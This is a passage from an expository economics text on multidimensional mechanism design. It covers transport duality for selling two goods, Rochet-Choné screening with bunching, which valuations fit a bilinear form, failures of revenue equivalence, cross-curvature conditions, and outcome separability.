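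They first use integration by parts to remove the gradient. In the two-photograph example, with U(0, 0) = 0, revenue becomes

(average of U where t_A = 1) + (average of U where t_B = 1) − 3·(average of U over the whole square).

For the optimal menu, this is 0.657 + 0.657 − 3·0.255 = 0.549.

We can picture revenue using sand and holes on the square. One unit of sand is spread along the right edge, another along the top edge, and a third lies at the corner (0, 0). Holes with a total volume of 3 are spread evenly over the square. Revenue is the total of U over the sand minus the total of U over the holes. The sand at the corner doesn't affect revenue because U is zero there.

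Utility rises by at most 1 dollar for each extra dollar of value, so moving sand from t to s changes U by at most the distance |t_A − s_A| + |t_B − s_B|. If the sand fills all the holes, the total distance it travels is therefore an upper limit on the revenue of every menu. This distance can leave out moves to types with higher values and moves that spread a heap without changing its average position. The first kind can't lower the total of U over the sand because U never decreases, and the second can't because U is convex, so the limit still holds.

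The following plan reaches the revenue of the optimal menu:

- The types who buy nothing occupy one third of the square, so their holes have a volume of 1. The sand from the corner fills them for free because it moves only to higher values.
- In the region where the buyer takes A, the sand on the right edge moves straight left. The holes have a density of 3, so a strip of width 1/3 absorbs all of it, which is why the region begins at 2/3. The sand on the top edge does the same in the region for B, and the two movements together cost 0.065.
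- The remaining sand moves left and down into the region where the buyer takes the pair, at a cost of 0.484.

The total cost is 0.549, so no menu can earn more.

Daskalakis and colleagues proved that the minimum transport cost always equals the maximum revenue a menu can earn, so every optimal menu can be proved optimal this way. Earlier methods ignored the requirement that U be convex. Ignoring it amounts to not letting sand be spread for free, so those methods worked only when the requirement didn't affect the answer.

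### A convex program is not a formula

A designer can use the duality theorem to confirm a good guess, but not to come up with one. *A Tale of Two Monopolies* (2025) explains that finding the optimal mechanism with the theorem requires first guessing how to rearrange the sand and then solving the transport problem, with "no general recipe available" for either step.

Small changes in the distribution of values can change the form of the optimal menu. *A Note on Selling Optimally Two Uniformly Distributed Goods* (2014) shows that if the two values are uniform between c and c + 1, the optimal menu offers only the pair when c is about 0.092 or more. Daskalakis and colleagues extended this result, showing that for any number of goods, selling only the complete bundle is optimal if c is large enough. But for any fixed c, it stops being optimal once there are enough goods.

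Lotteries can also be necessary to maximize revenue. If one good's value is uniform between 4 and 16 and the other's is uniform between 4 and 7, the optimal menu has two options. For 12 dollars, the buyer gets both goods. For 8 dollars, the buyer gets the second good and a 50% chance of getting the first.

For goods with values uniform between 0 and 1, *Duality and Optimality of Auctions for Uniform Distributions* (2014) proposes a general pricing rule. With m goods, the rule sets the price for any r of them so that a buyer who values only those r goods buys something with probability r/(m + 1). With two goods, these probabilities are 1/3 and 2/3, so the price is 2/3 for one good and 0.862 for both. The paper proves that the rule is optimal for up to six goods.

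With a single good, a fixed price is always optimal, and the distribution of the buyer's values determines only what that price is. With several goods, the distribution also determines what kind of menu is best, as Kleiner and Manelli (2019) emphasize in *Strong duality in monopoly pricing*. Sergiu Hart and Philip Reny found an example with two goods in which raising the buyer's values, in the sense of stochastic dominance, lowers the revenue from the best menu.

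### Products with adjustable quality

The second classic use of the convexity result concerns a seller who can adjust the quality of a product. Rochet and Choné (1998), in *Ironing, Sweeping, and Multidimensional Screening*, studied a monopolist whose products have several features. Suppose that there are two, such as the size of a print and the quality of its paper. A product x = (x_1, x_2) is worth x·t to a buyer of type t and costs the seller (x_1² + x_2²)/2 to make. If types are spread uniformly over a set T, substituting x = ∇U(t) gives a profit proportional to

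∫_T [t·∇U(t) − U(t) − ½|∇U(t)|²] dt.

Completing the square shows that maximizing this is the same as minimizing

∫_T [½|∇U(t) − t|² + U(t)] dt

over convex functions U that are never negative. If the seller knew the buyer's type, the most profitable product would be x = t. The first term measures the loss from selling something else, and the second is the utility that the seller leaves to buyers.

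With a single feature and types uniform between 0 and 1, the solution gives each type t above 1/2 a product of quality x = 2t − 1 and gives the rest nothing. This quality equals Myerson's virtual value, and every type above 1/2 gets a different product.

With two features, the requirement that U be convex usually prevents this complete separation. Rochet and Choné showed that bunching, in which different types buy the same product, is robust in such problems, even when the distribution is very regular. With one feature, a seller needs Myerson's ironing only for irregular distributions. Rochet and Choné generalized ironing to sweeping, which spreads mass among types that buy the same product, like the free spreading of sand in the transport problem.

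The quadratic cost makes the objective strictly convex, so there is exactly one solution, and we can use calculus to derive conditions that it must satisfy. Daskalakis and colleagues could not use this approach because their seller can supply one unit of each good at no cost but cannot supply more, so they used duality instead.

### Excluded, bunched and separated types

McCann, Rankin and Zhang (2024), in *The Monopolist's Free Boundary Problem in the Plane*, divide buyers into three groups according to the shape of U:

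- Excluded types buy nothing, and U is zero.
- Bunched types lie on line segments. All types on a segment buy the same product, and each segment reaches the edge of the set of types.
- Separated types each buy a product that no other type buys.

For separated types, the two second derivatives of U, which are the rate at which the first feature improves with t_1 and the rate at which the second improves with t_2, add up to 3. The sum would be 2 if every buyer received the efficient product x = t, so the seller makes the products differ more than is efficient.

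In the standard test case, types are uniformly distributed on a square whose sides run from a to a + 1. Rochet and Choné described a solution with a full range of high-quality products and a limited choice of low-quality ones. McCann and Zhang (2023), in *Comment on “Ironing, Sweeping and Multidimensional Screening”*, proved that this solution was not self-consistent and indicated how to repair it.

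McCann, Rankin and Zhang then found that the pattern changes with a. When a = 0, the seller excludes some types and separates all the others. For small positive values of a, there are also two groups of bunched types, one on each side of the diagonal, on segments with one end on the left or lower edge of the square. When a is at least 11/2 − √2, or about 4.1, there is also a third group between these two and the excluded types. Its segments cross the diagonal at right angles, so types in this group with the same total t_1 + t_2 buy the same product. They did not determine the value of a between these cases at which the third group first appears.

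This description is still not a closed-form solution. Given the shape of the excluded region and the lengths of the segments, differential equations determine U everywhere else. The correct shape and lengths make all the pieces join smoothly, and a seller has to compute them to find the actual prices.

The excluded region reflects another difference from the case of one feature. If the seller raises all prices by a small amount ε, almost every buyer pays ε more, and only those with utility below ε leave. With two features, these buyers typically occupy a corner whose area is proportional to ε², so the gain exceeds the loss. Mark Armstrong proved in 1996 that the seller always excludes some buyers if the set of types has no flat edges. But *Monopolist Nonlinear Pricing in a Seller's Market* (O'Brien, 2026) showed that the excluded share falls to zero as demand rises equally for all buyers.

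### The boundary between bunched and separated types

The boundary between bunched and separated types is the hardest part of the solution to describe, because it is not known in advance. The best-understood part borders segments with one end on the edge of the set of types, where the edge is smooth and the seller distorts the product outward. McCann, Rankin and Zhang call this part tame and proved that its dimension is less than 2, a bound that still allowed an extremely jagged, fractal-like shape.

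Two papers from March 2026 improved on this. *On the Hausdorff Dimension and Singularities of the Monopolist's Free Boundary Curve* (McCann, O'Brien and Rankin, 2026) showed that the tame boundary has dimension one and is a continuous curve, except perhaps at isolated points. *Global Regularity and Free Boundary Geometry in the Planar Choné-Rochet Model* (Chen, Figalli and Zhang, 2026) ruled out these exceptional points and proved that the curve's direction changes continuously. Together, the two arguments show that the curve is infinitely smooth except on a small closed set that contains no stretch of the curve.

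These results depend on U being smooth enough near the edge of the set of types, which is now in doubt. In an October 2026 revision, McCann, Rankin and Zhang reported that their earlier proof of the required smoothness contained an error and that some of the claims were false. For example, smoothness fails on certain triangles. Chen and colleagues' theorems on smoothness up to the edge relied on the same estimates and "appear currently incomplete".

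The division into three groups and the equation for separated types do not depend on the disputed smoothness. The description of the square and the results about the tame boundary now hold only if U is smooth enough up to the edge. McCann, Rankin and Zhang believe U is this smooth on the squares, but have not yet proved it.

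## Which preferences can be written in bilinear form, and which cannot?

Some valuations look nonlinear but fit the form x·t + c(x) once the designer describes outcomes or types differently. Others do not fit this form when outcomes and types are described by any finite list of numbers, though a designer can still solve some problems that involve them. Utility is quasi-linear in both cases.

### The finite-sum test

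A valuation fits the bilinear form after relabelling exactly when it is a finite sum of products, plus terms that depend on the outcome alone or the type alone:

v(x, t) = f_1(x)·g_1(t) + ... + f_K(x)·g_K(t) + c(x) + d(t).

The designer uses the list (f_1(x), ..., f_K(x)) as the new outcome and (g_1(t), ..., g_K(t)) as the new type. The functions f_k and g_k can be arbitrarily nonlinear.

For example, the licence formula in the previous section could not describe magazines that differ in how quickly the value of an additional month falls. Suppose a magazine values x months at t·x − s·x²/2, where both t and s are private. This value is a sum of two products if we take (x, −x²/2) as the outcome and (t, s) as the type.

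A valuation fails the test if there are arbitrarily large groups of types in which no type's valuation, as a function of the outcome, is a weighted sum of the others. This is because, if the formula holds, every type's valuation is a weighted sum of the same K + 2 functions (f_1 to f_K, c and a constant), so among any K + 3 types, at least one type's valuation is a weighted sum of the others.

### Valuations that pass and valuations that fail

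Additive values for several goods can be written in bilinear form because they are already sums of products. So can values of the form t·x^r if everyone has the same known exponent r, because the designer can use x^r as the outcome.

Buyers who want only one photograph also fit the bilinear form, although they value the pair at max(t_A, t_B), which is not linear in the type. Offering the pair for 5 dollars has the same effect as offering A and B separately for 5 dollars each, so the designer can leave the pair off the menu. The remaining items are worth t_A and t_B, both linear in the type.

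Distances give one valuation that passes and one that fails. Suppose a town must choose a place x for a bench, and an agent who lives at t dislikes being far from it. If the loss is the square of the distance, then

−|x − t|² = 2x·t − |x|² − |t|²,

which passes. The term −|t|² doesn't affect which place the agent prefers, but it can affect participation. If staying out is worth 0 to everyone, an agent at t must get a utility of at least |t|² after the designer drops this term.

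The valuation −|x − t|, where the loss is the distance between x and t, cannot be written in bilinear form. If x is a location on a street and t is an agent's home, the agent's valuation, plotted against x, has a sharp peak at t. The valuations of agents who live elsewhere are smooth at t, so no weighted sum of them can produce that peak.

The valuation 1 − exp(−t·x), which levels off as x grows, fails too, because exponential curves with different rates are never weighted sums of each other. However, it equals the infinite sum

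t·x − (t·x)²/2 + (t·x)³/6 − ...

If t·x is at most 1, the first three terms overestimate the valuation by at most 0.042. A designer can treat these three products as the valuation, and an agent could then gain at most 0.042 by lying. Failing the test therefore matters less when a few products approximate the valuation well.

### Lotteries make every valuation linear

If there are only K deterministic outcomes, every valuation fits. Let the type be the list of the agent's values for the K outcomes, and let x be the list of their probabilities. An agent who ranks lotteries by expected value then has the valuation

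v(x, t) = x_1·t_1 + ... + x_K·t_K.

Ma and colleagues use this case to motivate the bilinear form, and Curry and colleagues call the product form "fully general" because of it. *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis* (Frongillo and Kash, 2012) also allows infinitely many outcomes, because it treats the whole valuation function as the type. The value of any given outcome is linear in that function. For example, if one agent's valuation function is the average of two other agents' functions, that agent's value for each outcome is the average of their values for it.

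This method can require a very long list. With m goods, there are 2^m − 1 non-empty bundles, and a buyer may have a separate value for each. For 10 goods, a type has 1,023 entries instead of the 10 that an additive buyer needs, and for 20 goods it has more than a million. Partial knowledge of preferences can shorten the list. If only pairs of goods can have a private bonus, a type for 10 goods needs 55 entries, one for each of the 10 goods and one for each of the 45 pairs.

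The new types may also fill very little of the space they are in. Suppose the bench can go to 0, ½ or 1 on a street of length 1. An agent at t then has the type

(−t, −|½ − t|, −(1 − t)).

As t moves from 0 to 1, this list traces a bent line in three-dimensional space. Agents at the two ends have the types (0, −½, −1) and (−1, −½, 0). Their midpoint is (−½, −½, −½), but no agent has this type, because an agent equally far from both ends lives at the middle site. The set of types is therefore not convex.

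### Which results need a convex set of types

Convex functions still describe truthful mechanisms when the set of types is not convex. Frongillo and Kash proved that a mechanism is truthful on any set of types exactly when it comes from a convex function on the set's convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains it. The earlier argument for convexity also covers the hypothetical types added to form the hull, because they can choose from the same menu as the actual types. Rochet's cyclic monotonicity condition does not require a convex set of types either.

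Convexity matters when the designer wants to check only some of the possible lies. If the valuation is linear and the set of types is convex, a mechanism is truthful whenever neither of two nearby types can gain by pretending to be the other. For the bench, a mechanism can pass this check and still not be truthful.

Suppose the designer offers a bench at ½ for 0.25 dollars, or a free coin toss that puts the bench at 0 or 1. The coin toss is worth −0.50 to every agent, because the distances to the two ends add up to 1. Agents between ¼ and ¾ therefore prefer the bench at ½. Suppose the mechanism gives the coin toss to agents who report ¼ or less and the bench at ½ to everyone else. No agent gains from a small lie. An agent at ¼ is indifferent, and agents near 1 get the same result from any nearby report. But an agent at 1 gets −0.50 − 0.25 = −0.75 from reporting truthfully and could get −0.50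 by claiming to live at 0.

*Convex Choice* (Kartik and Kleiner, 2024) identifies the problem in such cases. The agents who prefer the coin toss live at both ends of the street, with others in between, so they do not form a convex set. Preferences have convex choice if, for any finite set of options, the types that strictly prefer a given option form a convex set. Apart from complications with ties, this is the condition under which ruling out profitable lies between nearby types on the line joining two types also rules out profitable lies between those two types.

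Convex choice can hold even when the set of possible values is not convex. If the designer never uses lotteries, an agent's extra value for one site over another never switches between rising and falling as the agent's location moves along the street. Weak monotonicity, which compares only two types at a time, then guarantees that truthful payments exist.

With lotteries, convex choice is much more restrictive. Kartik and Kleiner proved that it essentially requires either that a single number determines each type's preferences or that utility can take the form f(x)·t + c(x). The theorem needs regularity conditions, such as types filling the whole space and utility being smooth in the type. If preferences depend only on the distance between outcome and type, essentially only squared distance satisfies convex choice, possibly with different weights for different directions.

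The theorem is consistent with the general method above because that method replaces the original type with a list of values. Kartik and Kleiner keep the original type because it may have a meaning of its own, such as a person's ability or political views. They conclude that problems with multidimensional types and lotteries are unlikely in general to have a useful description of all truthful mechanisms unless preferences take the form f(x)·t + c(x).

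### Agents who distort probabilities

The lottery method requires agents to value a 25 percent chance of a photograph at a quarter of the photograph's value. Many people give small chances more weight than that. Suppose an agent values a chance q at q^δ times the full value, where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = ½, a 25 percent chance is worth half as much as the photograph.

The valuation t·q^δ passes the finite-sum test if everyone has the same known δ. When δ is private, no finite list of functions works, because the curves q^δ for different exponents are not weighted sums of each other. *Strategy-proof Selling* (2024) points out that Myerson's standard proof techniques do not apply here, because the indirect utility is not a maximum of functions that are linear in δ.

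Even the order of the types depends on the probability. At a chance of 80 percent, an agent with a higher δ would pay more for one additional percentage point, but at 5 percent, an agent with δ = 0.9 would pay less for it than an agent with δ = 0.3. *Optimal Strategy-proof Mechanisms on Single-crossing Domains* (2024) avoids this problem by using such preferences only for high probabilities, where the order stays the same, and relies on that order instead of linearity.

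Frongillo and Kash mention that treating every lottery as an outcome in its own right also makes the valuation linear again. A type must then include a separate value for every possible lottery, even if there is only one photograph.

### When one agent's information changes another's value

Relabelling can only fix the shape of a valuation, so it cannot help when the problem is that values are interdependent. Suppose a dealer and a collector both want a signed print. The dealer privately knows two numbers: a, the profit from a customer who likes the artist, and s, a measure of how likely the signature is to be genuine. The print is worth a + s to the dealer and 2s to the collector, so both values are linear in the dealer's information.

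| Dealer's information (a, s) | Value to dealer | Value to collector | Efficient owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 2) | 6 | 4 | Dealer |
| (1, 5) | 6 | 10 | Collector |

The dealer values the print at 6 in both cases and so ranks the items on any menu the same way. The designer could give the print to the right person only if the dealer were indifferent between winning and losing. The same conflict arises when a + s is 7 or 8, and no single price difference can make the dealer indifferent in all these cases.

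Philippe Jehiel and Benny Moldovanu showed in 2001 that this problem is general. When an agent's information has several dimensions and affects other agents' values, a mechanism usually cannot be efficient and also make honest reporting each agent's best strategy, even if honesty only has to be best on average. With private values, the VCG mechanism is efficient whatever form the valuations take.

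### How revenue equivalence fails

With bilinear valuations, the allocation rule determines how fast utility rises with the type, and therefore determines payments up to a constant. *Mechanism Design Without Revenue Equivalence* (Carbajal and Ely, 2012) shows how this can fail for other valuations.

In their main example, a buyer of type t, between 0 and 1, gains t dollars per unit for the first t units of a good and loses t dollars per unit after that:

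v(x, t) = t·x if x ≤ t, and 2t² − t·x if x > t.

The efficient rule gives type t exactly t units. The seller can implement it by giving the units away, because each buyer then asks for the amount they value most. The seller can also charge type t a price of t²/2. Buyers still report truthfully, because a buyer who reports r below t gets utility t·r − r²/2, which rises until r = t, and a buyer who reports more than t gets a lower value and pays more. Both mechanisms assign the same quantities and give type 0 a utility of 0. If types are uniformly distributed, the seller earns 1/6 on average by charging t²/2 and nothing by giving the units away.

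The reason is a kink in the valuation. For a fixed quantity x, the value rises at rate 3x as the type t approaches x from below, and at rate x just above it. The efficient rule puts every type at its own kink, so utility can rise with the type at more than one rate. It rises at rate 2t if the units are free and at rate t if the seller charges t²/2, and any rate in between is also possible. A rate of 3t would require the seller to pay buyers t²/2, and they would then exaggerate their types.

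Carbajal and Ely replace revenue equivalence with a revenue inequality. Once the lowest type's utility is fixed, the allocation rule sets upper and lower limits on every other type's payment. Two truthful payments for the same type can differ by at most the gap between the two slopes, added up over all types from the lowest to that one.

Suppose two residents of a street each lose utility equal to their distance from a bench. Any place between their homes minimizes the total distance, so the designer can choose among these places. If the designer puts the bench at the home closer to the start of the street, neither resident needs to pay anything. The resident who lives there already has the best place, and the other can only push the bench further away by misreporting where they live.

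VCG payments cannot always be zero, because VCG charges each resident for the other's distance, plus an amount that does not depend on the resident's own report. If a resident at the start of the street has a utility of 0, VCG pays each resident an amount equal to the bench's distance from the start. Carbajal and Ely studied the same problem in a square city and found that, for the corresponding rule, VCG requires the largest subsidies of any truthful payment scheme, while another truthful scheme requires no payments.

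Kinks also appear in models of loss aversion. Suppose a buyer's type t is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1. The buyer expects to get t units of a good, values each unit at t dollars, and feels an additional loss of 0.20 dollars for each unit below the expected amount. Carbajal and Ely's solution gives nothing to types below 0.4, the expected amount to types between 0.4 and 0.6, and one unit, for 0.62 dollars, to types above 0.6. Average revenue is about 0.309 dollars, compared with 0.25 when buyers are not loss-averse. A buyer with t = 0.61 pays slightly more than the unit is worth, because getting nothing would feel worse.

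When types form a convex set and values do not change arbitrarily fast with the type, revenue equivalence holds again if the valuation is convex in the type, if it is differentiable in the type, or if there are only finitely many outcomes. Bilinear valuations are both convex and differentiable in the type. The finite case matters in practice. If the bench can go to only three places, almost no agent is at a kink, so the allocation rule determines payments as usual.

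### Convex programs without bilinear valuations

A seller's problem with bilinear valuations is a convex program because the average of two convex functions is convex. Figalli, Kim and McCann (2009), in *When Is Multidimensional Screening a Convex Program?*, asked which other valuations have this property. They consider a seller facing buyers with private types, and make the following assumptions:

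- Outcomes and types are lists of the same length from bounded sets, and the valuation is smooth.
- For each type, the rates at which an outcome's value rises with the entries of the type identify the outcome. The same is true with the roles of outcomes and types exchanged.
- For each type, these lists of rates form a convex set as the outcome varies, and again the same is true with the roles exchanged.
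- Buyers choose outcomes and not lotteries.

Figalli and colleagues call the indirect utility from a menu b-convex, after their symbol b for the valuation. These functions generalize convex functions because an item's utility need not be affine in the type. The problem can be a convex program only if the average of any two b-convex functions is also b-convex.

To see when this is true, take a type s and two outcomes x_0 and x_1. For a weight λ between 0 and 1, let x_λ be the compromise outcome whose value rises with the type, at s, at the weighted average of the rates for x_0 and x_1. The assumptions guarantee that there is exactly one such outcome. Figalli and colleagues' condition is equivalent to

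v(x_λ, t) − v(x_λ, s) ≤ (1 − λ)·[v(x_0, t) − v(x_0, s)] + λ·[v(x_1, t) − v(x_1, s)]

for all choices of s, t, x_0, x_1 and λ. In other words, if the compromise is priced so that type s gets the average utility from the two outcomes, no other type gets more than its own average.

They call this condition non-negative cross-curvature, because it is also a condition on a fourth derivative of the valuation, taken twice in the outcome and twice in the type along suitable paths. When the outcome and the type are single numbers, it becomes

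v_xxtt − v_xxt·v_xtt / v_xt ≥ 0,

where the subscripts indicate derivatives.

### Why the condition is necessary and sufficient

Suppose two menus give utilities U_0 and U_1, and type s picks x_0 from the first and x_1 from the second. The designer can offer s the compromise x_λ at a price that gives s the weighted average of U_0(s) and U_1(s). By the inequality, this offer gives every other type at most the same weighted average of its own two utilities. Doing this for every s produces a menu that gives each type exactly its weighted average, so the condition is sufficient.

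For the converse, suppose the inequality fails for some s, t, x_0, x_1 and λ. Take one menu with only x_0 and another with only x_1. A menu that gives every type the average of its utilities from these two must make s's utility rise at the average rate, and only x_λ does that. But at the price that gives s its average utility, t would get more than its own average from x_λ. So no menu gives every type its average utility.

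The valuations 1 − exp(−t·x) and exp(t·x) − 1, where x and t lie between 0 and 1, fail the finite-sum test and illustrate this. For each valuation, one menu offers only x = 0 and the other offers only x = 1, both for free.

If the valuation is 1 − exp(−t·x), the average utility is (1 − exp(−t))/2, which is 0.316 for type 1. To give types just above 0 their average, the seller must offer them close to half a unit at a price close to 0. Type 1 would then take the same offer and get about 1 − exp(−½) = 0.393, more than its average, so the valuation violates the condition.

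With exp(t·x) − 1, each additional bit of x is worth more than the last. Type 1's average utility is 0.859, but half a unit for free gives it only 0.649. The seller can offer half a unit to types near 0 and more to higher types, up to 0.685 units for 0.125 dollars, which gives type 1 exactly 0.859. The cross-curvature is positive everywhere, so the same method works for any two menus.

The program also needs a condition on the seller's costs. Figalli and colleagues assume that if the seller offered every product at cost, each product would be some type's favourite. The seller's losses are then a convex function of U. If either this cost condition or the cross-curvature condition holds strictly, the optimal mechanism is essentially unique and changes only slightly when costs, valuations or the distribution of types change slightly. They also extend Armstrong's result that the seller always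 excludes some buyers if the set of types, suitably relabelled, has no flat sides.

### Where the bilinear case sits

For a bilinear valuation, the compromise outcome is the ordinary weighted average of x_0 and x_1, and both sides of the inequality are equal. The cross-curvature is zero everywhere, so bilinear valuations lie on the boundary of the set of valuations that satisfy the condition, and an arbitrarily small change can make them violate the condition.

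Figalli and colleagues give the example

v(x, t) = x·t + F(t)·G(x).

This satisfies the condition if F and G are convex with slopes below 1 and the sets of outcomes and types are sufficiently rounded. It violates the condition if F is strictly convex at some type and G curves downwards in some direction at some outcome. They conjecture that the bunching Rochet and Choné found survives small changes of the first kind, but does not generally survive those of the second.

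This valuation passes the finite-sum test with one additional entry, G(x), whichever way G curves. But the relabelled outcomes (x, G(x)) lie on a curved surface, and mixtures of them lie off it, so the seller can offer those mixtures only through lotteries. The cross-curvature condition can distinguish the two directions of curvature, but the finite-sum test cannot.

Under Figalli and colleagues' conditions, the seller can leave out lotteries without losing profit. Suppose some type s receives a lottery. The seller can replace it with the compromise outcome that has the same average rates and leave s's utility unchanged. By the inequality, no other type finds the new offer more attractive than the lottery, and the cost condition ensures that the seller's profit does not fall. This result is compatible with Kartik and Kleiner's because, although lotteries would make truthfulness harder to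 check, this seller does not need them. Lotteries are harder to avoid with several agents and Bayesian incentive compatibility, because each agent is uncertain about the others' reports and so faces a lottery even if the mechanism is deterministic.

Bilinearity is therefore not necessary for a convex program, and it is sufficient only if the set of outcomes is convex and the costs are suitable. *Convexity and multi-dimensional screening for spaces with different dimensions* (Pass, 2011) proves that the convexity assumption on outcomes is necessary, and gives an example with a bilinear valuation. A seller can make one indivisible good for 1 dollar, and buyers value it at between 1 and 2 dollars, with many buyers near each end of this range and few in the middle. Prices of about 1.34 and 1.66 dollars are equally profitable, and every price in between is less profitable. If the seller could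 also make versions of any lower quality y between 0 and 1, at a cost of y², the set of outcomes would be convex, and there would be only one best menu, which would be more profitable than either price.

Pass also studied cases where outcomes and types have different numbers of entries. If types have more, the convexity condition can hold only if the extra entries don't affect what buyers choose. For example, if cars differ only in size, and buyers differ in family size and income, the condition requires that each buyer's choice at any prices depend only on a single number computed from family size and income.

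## What is outcome separability, and what does it rule out?

Outcome separability requires the set of global outcomes to be the product of the agents' sets of local outcomes, X = X_1 × ... × X_n, so the designer can choose each agent's local outcome without checking what the others get. Unlike quasi-linear utility and bilinear valuations, which describe each agent separately, it concerns what the agents receive together.

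### Local outcomes from preferences

This formula takes the local outcomes as given, but a designer usually starts with a list of global outcomes, such as "buyer 1 gets A and buyer 2 gets B". Ma and colleagues derive the local outcomes from the agents' preferences. Two global outcomes x and y count as the same for agent i, written x ~_i y, if no possible type of agent i ever cares which of them happens:

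u_i(x, p; t_i) = u_i(y, p; t_i) for every type t_i and payment p.

A local outcome for agent i is a group of global outcomes that are all the same to agent i. For example, if buyer 1 cares only about their own purchases, "buyer 1 gets A and buyer 2 gets B" and "buyer 1 gets A and nobody gets B" belong to the same local outcome for buyer 1.

Outcomes are separable if the designer can combine the agents' local outcomes in any way. In symbols, for any global outcomes x^1, ..., x^n, one for each agent, there must be a global outcome z in X with

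z ~_i x^i for every agent i.

Ma and colleagues state a test that involves only two agents at a time. For any two outcomes x and y and any two agents i and j, there must be a z with z ~_i x and z ~_j y. If there are only two agents, this is the same as outcome separability, but with three or more it is too weak.

Suppose three neighbours share a tennis court that they use only for singles, and none of them minds whom they play. Either two of them play or nobody does. If 1 stands for playing and 0 for not playing, the possible outcomes are

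(0, 0, 0), (1, 1, 0), (1, 0, 1) and (0, 1, 1),

which are the members of {0,1}³ with an even sum. Any two neighbours can have any pair of local outcomes, because the third can always make the number of players even. For example, if neighbour 1 should play and neighbour 2 should not, neighbour 3 plays. The problem therefore passes the two-agent test. But all three cannot play, and neither can one alone, so only four of the eight combinations are possible. If the designer offered each neighbour court time at a separate price, all three might accept.

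### Why separate menus need separability

Suppose a seller has one photograph and two buyers whose values are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. With only one buyer, the best menu would be a price of 1/2, which earns 1/4 on average. Offering this price to both buyers would earn 1/2 on average if the seller could serve both. But with probability 1/4, both accept, and the seller can serve only one of them.

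The true optimum is 5/12, which Myerson's auction achieves with a reserve price of 1/2. The calculation with separate menus gives 1/12 more because it counts 1 dollar of revenue when both buyers would accept. This happens with probability 1/4, and the auction then earns the lower of the two values, which is 2/3 on average. The difference is therefore 1/4 · (1 − 2/3) = 1/12.

The seller could toss a coin whenever both buyers accept. Each buyer would still accept exactly when their value is above 1/2, but revenue would fall to 3/4 · 1/2 = 3/8.

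With several items, a coin toss can also give buyers a reason to lie. Suppose photographs A and B cost 3 dollars each, and each buyer may choose one. Buyer 1 values A at 6 dollars and B at 5, so an honest buyer 1 chooses A. If buyer 2 also chooses A, a coin toss decides who gets it and the loser gets nothing, so buyer 1 expects a gain of 1/2 · 3 = 1.50 dollars. Claiming to prefer B would give buyer 1 a certain gain of 2 dollars.

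Menus can avoid such conflicts if their prices depend on the other agents' reports, as in the second-price auctions of the first section. In the optimal auction above, each buyer's price is the larger of 1/2 and the other buyer's report, so both buyers can accept only if their reports tie.

These prices have to be compatible for every combination of reports. Suppose each buyer's price were instead the larger of 1/2 and 99 percent of the other buyer's report. Buyers with values of 0.80 and 0.795 would face prices of about 0.787 and 0.792, and both would accept. Ma and colleagues' method also lets each agent's prices depend on the others' reports, but each agent chooses freely from the whole set of local outcomes, so the method can guarantee a possible global outcome only if every combination of local outcomes is possible.

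### Problems that fit

With a single buyer, the global outcome is the buyer's local outcome, so separability always holds, even if the seller has only one of each item.

Digital goods also satisfy outcome separability. *Competitive Auctions*, by Goldberg, Hartline and colleagues, studies auctions of items in unlimited supply. Physical goods satisfy separability too if the seller has, or can make, a copy for every buyer, even if making the copies is expensive.

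Procurement, in which the designer buys from several sellers, is outcome-separable if the designer can accept any set of offers. For example, a magazine that buys illustrations can order from all the artists, some of them or none. Procurement is not separable if the designer must get a particular job done. Karlin, Kempe and Tamir, in *Beyond VCG*, consider an auctioneer who hires a team for a complex task. If the task is to carry a parcel from one town to another through a third, and the parcel has to arrive, the problem is not separable because the auctioneer cannot hire only the courier for the first half. It would be separable if the auctioneer were allowed to hire any set of couriers, including one that covers only half the journey.

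### Problems that do not fit

In an auction of scarce goods, two buyers cannot both get the same original photograph. A lottery can give each buyer a 50 percent chance, provided that the seller uses one coin toss for both, since two separate tosses would produce two winners a quarter of the time. No lottery can give each buyer a 60 percent chance, because the two chances cannot add up to more than 100 percent.

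An auctioneer can resolve any conflict by giving someone nothing. Hartline (2013), in *Optimal Mechanisms*, calls such problems downward-closed, meaning that a designer who can serve a group of agents can also serve any subset of it. The tennis court problem is not downward-closed, because removing one of the two players leaves the other without a partner.

Public goods are an extreme case of what outcome separability rules out. *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* describes social choice as combining preferences into "a single joint decision", so every agent gets the same thing. Suppose two people who share an office choose among three pictures. There are nine combinations of local outcomes, but only the three in which both get the same picture are possible. With ten people, only three of 59,049 combinations are possible.

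Now suppose the designer can exclude people by putting a locked gate on the footbridge and choosing which neighbours get a key. Each neighbour can then have a key or not, independently of the other, so outcomes are separable. The neighbours still share the cost of the bridge, which the designer has to pay if anyone crosses.

In one-to-one matching, two workers cannot have the same job. If the firms are also agents, their outcomes must be consistent with the workers' outcomes, so worker 1 cannot work for firm A while firm A employs worker 2 or nobody. With two workers and two firms, each of the four agents has three local outcomes (either of two partners, or no partner). Only seven of the 81 combinations of these outcomes are matchings.

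Auctions in which each buyer wants at most one item have the same structure, with buyers matched to items. *Online Combinatorial Allocation with Interdependent Values* (2025) studies such auctions but uses "separability" for a different condition, a restriction on how valuations depend on the agents' private signals.

Externalities arise when an agent cares about what others receive. *Competitive Auctions for Markets with Positive Externalities* (2011) considers goods that are worth more to a buyer if other people have them. One of its models uses the valuation

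v_i(t_i, S) = t_i·w_i(S) + w′_i(S),

where S is the set of buyers who get the good, t_i is a private number, and w_i and w′_i are known functions. This valuation is bilinear if we treat w_i(S) as the outcome, but outcomes are generally not separable.

For example, suppose two people can each buy a messaging program, and each cares whether the other has it only if they have it themselves. Each person has three local outcomes: having nothing, having the program alone, and having it together with the other person. Buyer 1 cannot have it together with buyer 2 if buyer 2 has nothing. Only four of the nine combinations of local outcomes are possible, even though copies of the program cost nothing to make.

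Externalities can also work through budgets. *Mechanism Design for Auctions with Externalities on Budgets* (Zheng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) studies the sale of a divisible item to bidders whose budgets rise with their rivals' shares. Bidder i's budget is a constant α_i times the others' total share, so a bidder with α_i = 2 has a budget of 1.20 dollars if the others get 60 percent and 0.40 dollars if they get 20 percent. The bidder's local outcome must therefore include the others' shares. Like any hard budget, this one violates quasi-linearity.

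Zheng and colleagues measure efficiency by liquid welfare, which counts the smaller of each bidder's value and budget. The most efficient allocation usually gives the bidder with the highest value v a share of α/(v + α), which makes the bidder's value and budget equal. If α = 2, the share is 1/2 for v = 2 and 1/4 for v = 6. Reporting a higher value reduces the bidder's share, so no payments can make this allocation truthful. Zheng and colleagues found a truthful mechanism that always achieves at least a third of the highest possible liquid welfare, and proved that no truthful mechanism can guarantee more than half.

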